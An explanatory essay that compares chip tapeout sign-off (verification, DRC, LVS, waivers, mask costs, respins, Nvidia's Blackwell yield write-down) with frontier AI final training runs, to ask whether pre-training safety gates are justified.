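# Tapeout and frontier AI training runs: does the cost of chip masks support safety checks before training begins?

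## Tapeout, training runs and the question that connects them

Tapeout is the release of a finished chip design to the factory that will make the chip. Before tapeout, the design exists only as computer files, and correcting a mistake takes little more than the engineers' time. Afterwards, a mask maker uses the files to make masks, the patterned plates from which the factory prints the circuit. Correcting a mistake found after that takes months and costs money, so chip companies check a design very thoroughly before tapeout.

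AI companies make what looks like a similar commitment when they train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The training run can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and the company cannot recover the money it spends. Sensible engineers don't order masks for an unchecked design, so perhaps developers shouldn't start such a run before checking that the resulting model will be safe. A rule of this kind is a pre-run gate, which bars the developer from starting the final training run until it has passed stated checks. Whether the chip designer's reasons support such a gate depends on how people make chips, how they make models, and what they cannot undo in each case.

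### From design to tested chip

Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips. Others do only one. *How microchips are made*, an introduction from ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the printing machines, gives Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as examples of companies that only design chips. Its examples of foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs under contract, are TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC. For a company without a factory, tapeout also means handing the design to another firm.

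Design takes the most time. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a chip to manufacture takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Engineers first settle the architecture, which is how they divide the chip into blocks and how data moves between them. They then write it out in a hardware description language, along with programs to test it. Software translates the description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires. Power, packaging and heat need separate work. Throughout, engineers carry out functional verification, using simulation, proof and emulation to check that the design does what it should. The last step is sign-off, a set of checks that the design must pass, or have waived, before tapeout.

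Faults found at this stage are cheap to fix. Krishna and his co-authors, of the firm Verkor, had an AI system design an accelerator for language models. During testing, the system found that the formula in the design's arithmetic unit for computing exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, so it substituted a more precise one and continued. If the same flaw had reached a manufactured chip, fixing it would have required new masks.

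A mask is a quartz or glass plate that carries the microscopic image of one layer of the circuit. According to Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of a leading mask maker, the mask maker first converts the customer's design into pattern data for a machine that uses a laser or an electron beam to expose the pattern on a blank plate. The mask maker then develops and etches the exposed areas. Baas explains in *Photomasks*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, Davis, that the pattern is temporary while it is in the resist, a light-sensitive coating, and becomes permanent when it is etched into the chrome.

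Mask makers repair plates, but only where a plate departs from the customer's data, such as a leftover speck of chrome or a pinhole. Photronics inspects each plate for conformity to the design it received. If the designer has wired an adder wrongly, the mask will reproduce the error and pass inspection, and only a new plate can correct it. Customers also have little time to reconsider a design after ordering. Much of the company's work ships between one day and three weeks after the order, and customers sometimes require the first few layers within 24 hours of sending their data.

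A chip needs many masks because manufacturers build it up in layers. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a 2022 article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the most advanced chips have more than sixty printed layers, each with its own mask. The full collection, called the mask set, costs tens of millions of dollars for the newest processes.

Once the foundry has the masks, it can start printing. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, lists the steps as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. The foundry lays a thin film of material on a wafer, which is a slice of silicon, coats it with resist, prints the pattern, etches along it, and fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Then it begins the next layer. ASML's *Lithography principles* compares the printing step to projection. The foundry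 shines light through the mask, shrinks the image onto the wafer, then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Any error in the mask appears in every copy. The full sequence has hundreds of steps and can take up to four months.

Designers cannot test the physical chips until they have been packaged and powered on. SemiAnalysis estimates that Intel probably began handing over the design of its Ice Lake server chip for mask-making in early 2018, and the first chips powered on that December. (SemiAnalysis calls this handover "tape-in" and uses "tape out" for the first wafers, but tapeout more commonly refers to the release of the design.) If the tests reveal a design fault, the company needs a respin, which is another manufacturing pass with some or all of the masks replaced. A respin takes a few months, and masks for unaffected layers can be reused.

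Krishna and colleagues stress that a chip company, unlike a software company, cannot fix a bug by releasing a patch. This is nearly right, though companies sometimes work around a hardware fault by changing the software that runs on the chip, which leaves the circuit itself unchanged.

### From experiments to a released model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software, in which programmers write the instructions by hand. Training also differs from chipmaking, because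 the files at tapeout describe the entire circuit, while those at the start of a training run describe how to produce a model.

The final training run, which produces a released model, comes late in the work. Denain and Wu (2026) count everything from the first pass over the data to the last refinement as part of it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, they write that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train models that they never release. A smaller or shorter run that tests a recipe is a trial run. At the three companies they examined, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, most of the research computing budget went on work other than final training runs.

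Before the final run, the developer collects text and other data, removes duplicates, and filters out some of the material it does not want the model to learn. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, it does this by predicting what comes next. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little tendency to give useful answers. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

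A model in training is a file, and the developer saves copies of it at intervals, called checkpoints, from which training can resume. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the AI company's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, mentions such "snapshots" at various points in training, although most of the published results come from the final ones. If a run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training recipe, losing only the computing time since that checkpoint.

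A company may use a new model internally before outsiders have access to it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's system card in April. Before giving staff access, the company ran a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. This was the first time it had run such a review before internal use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release those models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

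Developers usually release a model either by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send requests, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A release gate is a rule that forbids both until the model has passed stated checks. A developer that keeps the weights can still change its mind after release. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights but have different safeguards. The general public gets Fable 5, with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and a small group of vetted partners gets Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted. The models' card appeared on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June Anthropic had changed how one group of Fable's filters behaved. By contrast, a chip company that changes its design after tapeout waits a few months for the corrected chips.

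### Lost money and lasting harm

People call both tapeout and AI development irreversible, and the word can mean two different things. One is sunk cost, which is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A sunk cost can only be avoided before the money is spent, and this is the simplest argument for checking a chip design before ordering masks. A final training run has sunk costs too, since the electricity and processor time are used up whether or not the model is any good.

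A company that wastes a mask set can order another. It may suffer badly in the meantime, and SemiAnalysis warns that delays of this sort could kill a start-up. But the damage falls mostly on the company, its backers and the customers waiting for the part, and it has a rough upper limit in the price of the masks and wafers plus the value of the lost months. (A fault that escapes every test and ships inside a car's brakes is a graver matter. It is also a different one, since the masks in that case were never scrapped.)

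The other thing is irreversible harm, such as deaths. Publishing a model's weights can lead to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Such a person can also remove the model's safeguards through further training, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. Publication is therefore irrevocable for any model, but whether irreversible harm follows depends on what the model can do and who wants to do it. For a model too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the risk.

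The danger can also arise before a developer decides to publish. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the copy would be as hard to recall as a published model, and it could lack all the precautions a developer might have taken before publishing. The same survey found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it also found that security at some companies may be too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker. Use inside the company can also be dangerous, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats from internal use separately from reversible ones. A release gate comes too late to prevent theft or internal accidents, which gives some reason to consider earlier points, including the start of training.

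The money a developer spends or loses on a training run is a poor guide to the harm the model could do. A developer can spend a fortune on a run that produces a useless model without harming anyone outside the company. Another run can go as planned, earn back its cost, and produce a model that helps someone build a weapon. An inexpensive run can also produce a capable model, because distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on advanced abilities cheaply.

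### The question in three parts

Whether the case for checking before tapeout is also a case for a pre-run gate comes down to three questions:

1. How much does it cost, and in what currency, to commit with a fault?
2. Can a check made beforehand find the fault?
3. Does the party that decides bear the loss?

The answers have to be considered together, because even a huge potential loss does not justify a check that cannot detect its cause, and an excellent check may not be worth the delay if the fault is cheap to correct later. Whether anyone has to impose the check depends on who bears the loss. A chip designer who skips verification pays for any new masks, so self-interest provides much of the incentive that a rule would otherwise have to create.

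A "fault" in an AI model can mean two things. Training may go badly and produce a disappointing model, in which case the developer bears the loss and, like a chip company, has every reason to prevent it. The model may also be dangerous, and then much of the loss may be external harm, which falls on people outside the company. A dangerous model need not look faulty to its developer, because the property that makes it dangerous can be part of what makes it valuable. For example, Anthropic blocks certain cybersecurity skills for the general public but offers the same skills to vetted defenders.

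The two cases also differ in what can be inspected. Before tapeout, engineers can examine the circuit that the foundry will print. Before a final training run, a developer can examine its data, training code, trial runs and earlier models, but the weights that will determine the finished model's behavior do not exist yet. How much those materials can reveal about the finished model is an empirical question.

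The analogy with tapeout may hold for some questions and fail for others, so each question needs testing separately. Different answers would call for different policies. If the losses are large and the available checks can find the faults, but outsiders bear the harm, there is a case for someone other than the developer deciding whether training can begin. If the developer bears the loss, a rule may only require what it would have done anyway. If no check before training can find the dangerous faults, requiring approval at that point adds delay and paperwork, and the effort belongs at a later stage, when there is a model to examine.

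## What is checked before a chip's masks are ordered

Before tapeout, a chip design passes through several forms: a written specification, the code that describes the hardware, a netlist (a list of components and the connections between them), and the layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer. Errors can enter at each step. Most sign-off checks compare one form of the design with an earlier form or with the foundry's limits.

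Foundries usually keep their rules confidential, but a few have published the rules and component models that designers need for older manufacturing processes. These process kits and the free software that works with them make it possible to follow a design through sign-off in detail.

### Functional verification

Functional verification checks the design's behaviour against the specification, mostly through simulation. A test program feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the design and checks the outputs against those of a reference model, or against conditions that engineers have derived from the specification. Engineers write some tests by hand and generate many more at random. A number called a seed determines each random test, so an engineer can replay a failing test exactly.

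Engineers cannot test a chip design on every possible input. An adder that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a simulator that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. Most blocks also have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

Engineers measure two main kinds of coverage. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests have exercised, counted in lines executed, branches taken or signals switched. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a list drawn up in advance that the tests have exercised, such as a reset arriving while a buffer is full. Chattar (2020), in slides from the chip designer Arm, sets a target of 95% for lines and branches, with "100% explained", so someone has to account for every line that no test reached. According to *Quis Custodiet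 Ipsos Custodes?* (Wood, 2020), the AI-chip company Graphcore had a stricter target of 100% for lines, expressions and signal switches, with a written waiver for each gap.

Even with full coverage, where the tests reach every line of the design, they can miss a wrong result. Mutation testing checks for this by adding deliberate faults to the design and seeing whether any test fails. Wood lists it among the sign-off criteria, but the sample checklist in the same slides marks it as "not gating", so a team may tape out without it.

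In formal proof, an engineer states a property, for instance that two processors never gain access to the same memory at once, and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible sequence of inputs. OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, defines separate stages for verification by simulation and by proof. For one of its blocks, the final stage in OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist* includes both 100% code coverage in simulation and proof of the stated properties. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state, and for large designs the software often can't finish it.

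A related proof, the equivalence check, covers the step in which software turns the hardware code into a netlist of gates. The design passes if the code and the netlist always compute the same function. OCDCpro describes an open-source procedure that uses a program called Yosys for this check.

Emulation comes closest to using the real chip. Engineers load the design into reprogrammable hardware, which runs it far faster than a simulation would, and then start an operating system and the software customers will run. A pass here is less exact, since it means the software behaved properly for as long as the engineers ran it.

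### Timing, power and electrical checks

A circuit can have the right logic and still be too slow. At each tick of the chip's clock, storage elements capture whatever values have reached them. A signal must arrive a little before the tick (the setup requirement) and must not change too soon after it (the hold requirement). Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and compares each total with these requirements. The margin left over is called the slack. mflowgen's *Route, Postroute, and Signoff*, a guide to another set of design tools, gives the pass mark for the hold report, which "must only have positive numbers".

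Delays vary with temperature, supply voltage and small differences in manufacture, so engineers repeat the analysis at the extremes, called corners. Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, a set of course materials, takes an encryption block through sign-off for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Software first divides the block's wires into 161,601 segments and calculates each one's resistance and capacitance. It then analyses nine corners: slow transistors at 100°C and 1.60 volts, typical ones at 25°C and 1.80 volts, and fast ones at −40°C and 1.95 volts, each with high, middle and low estimates for the wires.

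The clock period is 25 nanoseconds. The tightest setup slack is 0.97 nanoseconds in the worst slow corner, and the tightest hold slack is only 0.10 nanoseconds in the worst fast corner. Both pass, but the designers feared that wiring the block into a larger chip would use up the hold margin, so they inserted buffers to delay the signals and raised it to 0.13 nanoseconds.

Power analysis compares the estimated power consumption with a budget. The encryption block uses about 18.6 milliwatts at its highest-power corner, well within its budget. Voltage-drop analysis then checks whether every part of the circuit receives enough voltage. Power wires have resistance, so the voltage falls as current flows along them, and a gate that receives too little voltage switches slowly. At the worst point, the block loses 0.81 millivolts from a 1.60-volt supply, or 0.05%. Silicon Sprint gives the usual industry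 limit as 2% to 5%.

Electrical rule checks search the design for a list of connections known to be dangerous, such as a transistor input that nothing drives or a pin without protection against static electricity. The design passes if none of them appears. Some foundries' rule files include these checks with design rule checks (DRC), and others include them with layout-versus-schematic checks (LVS) (Koranne and Adke, 2011, *Automating Design Rule Waivers in SoC IP Reuse*).

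Antenna checks look for wiring that could damage transistors during manufacture. A large piece of metal attached to a transistor's gate collects charge while the factory is processing the wafer, and the resulting current may destroy the transistor. The software checks that the ratio of the metal's area to the gate's area stays under the foundry's limit. *Design rule check (DRC)*, a guide to preparing a 65-nanometre design for TSMC, gives the standard fix, which is to break a long wire and join the pieces with a short bridge on the metal layer above. The far part of the wire then has no path to the gate until the factory adds the bridge. LibreLane's *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables*, the manual for the software used in the Silicon Sprint course, shows that any antenna violation stops the process unless the user changes the setting.

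### Design-rule check

Design rule checking (DRC) compares the drawn shapes with the foundry's geometric rules. In SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*, rule m1.2 sets the minimum spacing between two pieces of metal on the first metal layer at 0.140 micrometres. The software measures every gap on that layer and fails any that is smaller, such as one of 0.135 micrometres, because wires printed too close together may merge and short the circuit. Rule m1.1 sets the minimum wire width at the same figure, since a thinner wire may break.

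Some rules concern whole regions. The German research institute IHP also publishes a process kit. IHP's *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules* require the first metal layer to cover between 35% and 60% of the chip. Factories polish the wafer flat between layers, and sparse areas polish unevenly, so designers fill the gaps with shapes that have no logical function. In Silicon Sprint's encryption block, 97,238 of the 135,258 cells are filler.

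The software needs only the layout and the rule file, not information about what the circuit is for. A layout passes if the software finds no rule violations. Silicon Sprint used two programs, Magic and KLayout, because each applies a somewhat different subset of the rules, and reports no violations. Both programs also wrote out the finished layout independently, and a shape-by-shape comparison of the two files found no differences.

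Not every rule in a rule file is mandatory. SkyWater marks some of its rules as recommendations and others as guidelines that the software doesn't check. One rule, about stray text labels, carries the remark "Not a gate for tapeout".

### Layout-versus-schematic check: one inverter

A layout can obey every geometric rule and contain the wrong circuit, which is why LVS exists. The smallest useful example is an inverter, a gate whose output is the opposite of its input. It has two transistors. When the input is low, the p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, VDD. When the input is high, the n-type transistor connects the output to ground, VSS. KLayout's *LVS Introduction*, from the manual of the open-source layout program, works through this circuit as follows:

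1. The software finds the devices. A transistor exists wherever a strip of polysilicon, the gate material, crosses an active region of silicon. If the crossing lies inside a specially treated area called an n-well, the transistor is p-type. The software also measures each transistor's width and length.
2. It traces the connections. Shapes that touch on the same conducting layer belong together. Shapes on different layers belong together only where a contact or a via, a vertical plug of metal, links them. Each connected group is a net.
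3. It writes a netlist, which records the net at every terminal of every transistor.
4. It compares this netlist with the one from the schematic, the circuit diagram that the layout is meant to implement.

The last step pairs up nets mostly by their neighbours rather than their names, as KLayout's *LVS Compare* describes. In the inverter, the input is the only net that connects to both gates, so the software can identify it immediately and work outwards to the rest. If a circuit is highly symmetrical, the software tries a pairing and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction.

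Now suppose that the designer forgets a via. In KLayout's inverter the supply rail is on the second metal layer, and vias connect it to the first. The missing via is the one that should join the p-type transistor's source to the rail, while the transistor's body (the silicon around it) keeps its own connection. The netlists then look like this:

| Terminal | Schematic | Correct layout | Layout without the via |
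|---|---|---|---|
| p-type source | VDD | net 2 | net 5 |
| p-type gate | IN | net 1 | net 1 |
| p-type drain | OUT | net 3 | net 3 |
| p-type body | VDD | net 2 | net 2 |
| n-type source | VSS | net 4 | net 4 |
| n-type gate | IN | net 1 | net 1 |
| n-type drain | OUT | net 3 | net 3 |
| n-type body | VSS | net 4 | net 4 |

The layout passes DRC. Leaving out a via doesn't narrow any wire or bring two wires closer together. SkyWater has a rule against floating wires, but it applies only to wires that reach neither a transistor nor a pin. Here the short wire still reaches the transistor, and the rail still reaches its pin.

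The layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check fails because the source and body of the p-type transistor share a net in the schematic but are on different nets in the layout. The schematic has four nets and the layout has five, so they cannot be matched one to one. A chip made from this layout could never drive its output high.

The second fault is in the specification. Suppose the rest of the system needs a signal passed on unchanged, but the specification calls for an inverter by mistake. The schematic shows an inverter and the layout implements it correctly. DRC finds no violations and LVS reports a match, but every chip will do the opposite of what its users need. LVS cannot detect the mistake because it compares the layout with a reference netlist "that is assumed to be correct", as Illinois Institute of Technology's student guide *LVS (layout vs. Schematic) using Gemini* puts it.

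Functional verification might catch the wrong gate, but only if the tests are based on something other than the faulty sentence in the specification. An engineer who writes a test from that sentence will expect an inverted output, so the test will pass. Running the customer's software on an emulated system is more likely to expose the error, because the people who wrote the software had their own idea of what the signal should mean.

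LVS can also miss faults it should catch if engineers set it up badly. KLayout lets an engineer declare two nets equivalent to track down a mismatch, but the manual warns against leaving the declaration in place for the final run because it may hide real errors. Because the comparison ignores most names, a layout with two of the chip's outer connections swapped can pass unless the engineer adds a check of the labels. mflowgen's *Layout-vs-Schematic (LVS)* says LVS must be run on exactly the file that went through DRC. Otherwise the engineer may have one layout that can be manufactured and another that implements the right circuit.

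### Checking against rules and searching for faults

DRC tests the layout against a rule file that lists every rule that counts, and LVS tests it against the schematic's netlist, which lists every device and connection. The software checks every item in these files. Two teams with the same files and settings will get the same answer, and a count of zero means that no listed violation exists anywhere on the chip.

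Functional verification has no such end, because there are too many situations to test and the specification, written in ordinary language, leaves much unsaid. A clean result means that the tests so far have found nothing, so the team has to decide when to stop looking. Wood asks in one slide, "What risk is acceptable?" In another, Wood describes a hypothetical team that has found and fixed three bugs a week for the four weeks before tapeout, and leaves the audience to decide whether it should go ahead. Finding bugs at a steady rate suggests that more remain.

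Wood's rule of thumb for random tests is to run more than ten times as many seeds as it took to find the last bug. If the last bug turned up at seed 2,000, the team would run more than 20,000. If each random test has a probability *p* of exposing some remaining bug, the chance that 20,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^20,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00015, so a team with 20,000 clean runs can be fairly confident that fewer than one random test in 6,600 would fail. The team has learned nothing about situations that its random generator never produces, or about errors that its tests don't look for.

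The other checks fall somewhere in between. Static timing analysis covers every path, but it relies on a model of the delays and on the clock speed the designer specifies. Formal proof covers every input, but the list of properties to prove is open-ended.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that verification takes up roughly half of project time, yet its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* records that only 14% of projects in the 2024 survey achieved first-silicon success. The lack of a complete standard also makes functional verification harder to use as a gate. An outsider who knows nothing about a chip can enforce "zero DRC violations", but to enforce "adequate functional verification", they would have to judge what is adequate. The same would be true of an AI safety check that searched for faults without a complete standard.

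### Waivers and signatures

Real designs rarely pass every check without violations. A decision to accept a known violation is called a waiver. The TSMC guide lists some violations that the foundry has waived before: areas where metal density is slightly too low, and static-protection violations inside ready-made connection cells that the designer can't alter. For a density waiver, the designer supplies a picture of the area, the required density and the density achieved. The guide lists other violations, including antenna violations and overlapping vias, as errors the designer must fix.

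Waivers accumulate when companies reuse circuit blocks, because each block brings its old violations into the new design. Koranne and Adke, who worked for the design-software company Mentor Graphics, found that a sample of its customers handled an average of 5,500 waivers in each round of checking, which took 2,280 hours, or about 25 minutes per waiver. With Mentor's software, the number that needed manual attention fell to 100. Koranne and Adke also warn that people who handle waivers manually may accidentally waive a real error, which can cost millions of dollars in unusable masks.

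The remedy is to tie each waiver to the exact block the foundry granted it for. The software computes a checksum of the block, a short code that changes if the block's contents change, and stores it with the waiver. If somebody later alters the block, the codes no longer match, so the software ignores the waiver and the engineers must look at the violation again.

Who may grant a waiver depends on the check. Koranne and Adke report that the foundry approves all waivers of its design rules. Nobody outside the design company needs to approve a gap in functional verification. The title and subtitle of Wood's paper suggest that verification engineers may be checking themselves. At Graphcore, the engineer filled in a certificate with questions such as whether the tests had reached full functional coverage. The reviewers discussed only the questions that weren't answered "yes", which saved time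 but meant that the review wouldn't catch a mistaken "yes".

OpenTitan spreads the responsibility more widely. A block's maintainers propose moving it to the next stage by editing a public file, and other contributors can challenge the proposal. For final sign-off, a Technical Committee reviews the design or appoints reviewers. They recheck the specification, the test plan and the waivers, and confirm that the team has completed or waived each code coverage item. The project then freezes the block and records the exact version. Exceptions stay visible in the checklists. The *HMAC Checklist*, for example, marks two items about automated testing "Done w/ waivers" and gives a short reason for each.

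The course in Silicon Sprint shows how easily an exception can be missed without these controls. Its first analysis found 19 violations at 15 places, where a signal changed too slowly or a gate had too much to drive. Silicon Sprint says these must be resolved before the physical checks. Three remained after repairs, but the team went on to the physical checks anyway and described all the violations as resolved. This matters little in a teaching exercise, but on a commercial chip a named person should have signed off on those three.

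### The foundry's power to refuse

The manufacturer does the last check. GlobalFoundries' *Essential Tapeout Checklist* requires a design to pass DRC before the customer can submit it. IHP uses its minimal set of 112 rules for what it calls "rejection tests". This set leaves out the antenna rules, so a design can pass these tests and still fail a full check.

*Tapeout*, a companion to the TSMC guide, describes the hand-off in more detail. The designers reach TSMC through a broker, Muse, and make a trial submission before the final one. TSMC requires them to run the latest version of all its DRC files. They upload the summaries with a checksum, and for the final submission they must document every remaining violation in a waiver request. Europractice (2025), which arranges places on shared wafers, warns its customers that TSMC can be strict about small things. When a design includes another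 company's circuit blocks, TSMC's staff merge these into the layout, and a minor typing error or a missing file means submitting the merge again. The customer may lose its place on that wafer because of the delay.

A foundry can refuse a layout that breaks its rules because the designer would have to redo the layout for a different factory's rules to get the chip made elsewhere. The foundry also has its own reasons to enforce the rules. They describe what its process can do, and a layout that breaks them may produce bad wafers and a dispute over who should pay. On a shared wafer, one customer's mistake can delay the others. A company that makes its own chips, as Intel does, has to rely on another of its departments to refuse such layouts, and that department answers to the same management as the designers.

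The foundry, however, enforces only the part of sign-off that has a complete written standard, which is its own design rules. The hand-off described in *Tapeout* includes the layout, the DRC summaries, the waiver requests and a packaging diagram, but no LVS report or test results. A foundry would therefore accept both the inverter with the missing via and the one that should not have been an inverter, and would print them as drawn. The designer is responsible for making sure the chip works, and pays for new masks if it doesn't.

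## What a faulty tapeout costs and how often it happens

The price of new masks depends mainly on the manufacturing process. Chipmakers name each process generation by a length in nanometres (nm), which once described the size of a transistor but is now only a label. Processes with smaller numbers are newer and make finer features, so they generally need more masks and more precise ones.

### Mask prices

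*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated mask prices for eight generations, using design tools, public disclosures and interviews with industry experts. In 2022, SemiAnalysis gave figures for two newer generations. The last column of the table divides each price by 100,000 to show how much the masks add to the cost of each chip if the company sells that many.

| Process | Mask set | Per chip, over 100,000 chips |
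|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | $0.65 |
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $1.05 |
| 130 nm | $290,000 | $2.90 |
| 90 nm | $560,000 | $5.60 |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $7.00 |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $12.50 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $22.50 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $57 |
| 7 nm | over $10 million | over $100 |
| 3 nm | about $40 million | about $400 |

Khazraee and his co-authors assumed nine layers of metal wiring wherever the process allows that many, and a chip with fewer layers needs fewer masks. Mask prices for an older process generation don't seem to fall much with time. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip that runs language models, puts a 28 nm mask set at $2 million to $3 million, close to the 2017 figure.

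A reasonable guess for the price of a mask set at 2 nm, the newest process in production, is $40 million to $80 million. Public figures for 2 nm tend to cover whole projects rather than masks. The price of a mask set roughly quadrupled over the two generations from 7 nm to 3 nm, so one more doubling would bring a 2 nm set to about $80 million. That extrapolates from two points, and the number of masks doesn't always rise. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a discussion among mask specialists, Aki Fujimura of the software firm D2S recalls that some chips needed more than 100 masks before foundries adopted extreme ultraviolet light at around 7 nm. With the new light, one mask could replace two or three, and the count fell.

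### Masks as a share of the project

International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, estimates that developing a large 2 nm chip costs $725 million. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that this includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which checks the design for faults. A mask set at $40 million to $80 million would equal 6% to 11% of the total. On these figures, verification costs two to four times as much as the masks.

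The total is probably too high for most chips. Shilov points out that IBS assumes a company with no existing designs. Start-ups license many of their circuit blocks, and large companies reuse their own. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that the figure covers a platform of several chips, as when Apple based nine processors on one family of 3 nm processes. Some sources still quote it as the price of one chip, including TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025).

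SemiAnalysis makes a similar complaint about design-cost charts from IDC and McKinsey. Its staff had worked with several start-ups that produced 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software, design and tapeout. For 2 nm and below, Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* says only that the cost from design to working silicon "can easily top $100 million".

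Masks make up a larger share of the budget when the total is lower. If a 7 nm set costs $10 million, it takes up 13% to 20% of a start-up's budget. At 2 nm, even the lowest guess for the price of a set would be 40% of a $100 million project. The share also depends on the kind of chip. Khazraee and colleagues found that masks made up as much as 90% of the one-off costs of some Bitcoin and Litecoin mining chips, which repeat one small circuit many times and so need little design work. For chips on old processes with many licensed blocks, the share could be as low as 5%.

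How much these costs matter depends on sales volume. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant in the same discussion as Fujimura, had a client whose customer made chips for the military. He notes that the United States has only 19 B-2 bombers, so the price of masks matters even in a military budget. A 28 nm mask set at $2.25 million would add about $118,000 to the cost of each chip if 19 were made, but only $2.25 if a million were made. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron says that mask cost is seldom the only reason for deciding against something, but it is always part of the discussion.

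### What a company can still change

A company can fix some faults after tapeout without paying for a full new set of masks. A foundry builds a chip's transistors first, then the wires above them. If the fault is only in the wires, the company can order a metal-only respin, which replaces the masks for a few layers of wires or vias and reuses the rest. The inverter with the missing via, described earlier, would need one new mask, for the layer that should have contained the via.

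Designers prepare for such repairs by scattering spare cells, which are unconnected logic gates, around the chip. Suppose a chip inverts a signal that the system needed unchanged. By changing only the wiring, the designer can route the signal through a spare inverter nearby, which cancels the first inversion. Spare cells can't supply a larger memory or a redesigned block. Those changes affect the transistors, so the company needs an all-layer respin and has to pay for a nearly complete mask set.

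A metal-only respin can cost much less than a full new mask set. If a set of 60 masks costs $40 million, the average mask costs about $670,000, and replacing five would cost around $3.3 million. SemiAnalysis reports that revisions generally affect the critical layers, which need the most expensive masks, so the true figure may be higher.

Time is harder to save. *ZettaLith* (2025), another proposal for an AI chip, allows two to three months to turn the design data for a leading-edge chip into finished masks. Processing the wafers can then take up to four months, so a company that replaces every mask may wait six or seven months for its next chips. To shorten the wait, it can ask the foundry to hold back part of the first batch once the transistors are complete. If the finished chips turn out to have a wiring fault, the foundry adds corrected wiring to the held wafers without making the transistors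 again. Before ordering new masks, engineers can also test a repair on a single finished chip by cutting and joining its wires with a focused ion beam.

Some companies make a smaller commitment first by putting a risky block on a shared test wafer. Several customers' designs share one mask set, and each customer pays for the area it uses. If ten customers split a 28 nm mask set equally, each pays about $225,000. Each customer receives a small batch of chips to measure and has to fit the organiser's timetable.

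A fault that reaches the finished product may not require new masks, because many processors have built-in switches for turning off new features. In 2014 Intel found a fault in the part of its Haswell processors that coordinated access to shared memory. Instead of replacing the chips, Intel disabled the feature by distributing new microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor loads when it starts.

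### Blackwell: working chips, but too few of them

In August 2024, Nvidia (2024) told investors that it had changed a mask for Blackwell, its new generation of AI processors, to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said the change was complete and had required no functional changes, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. In October he called the problem a design flaw and "100% Nvidia's fault", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

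Blackwell shows that a chip design can meet its specification and still be difficult to manufacture. The good chips computed correctly, so more functional verification would probably not have helped. Nvidia's engineers needed to predict how the physical chip would behave in production, which is hard to do before the first chips are made.

The fault shows up in Nvidia's accounts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter. Nvidia attributed the fall mainly to a higher proportion of new products and to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material, which are allowances for stock it no longer expects to sell at full value. The Next Platform puts the write-down at $908 million and says most of it was for failed Blackwell parts. That is more than twenty times the price of a 3 nm mask set, and masks for Blackwell's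 older process are cheaper. Nvidia could easily absorb the loss, since its net income that quarter was $16.6 billion.

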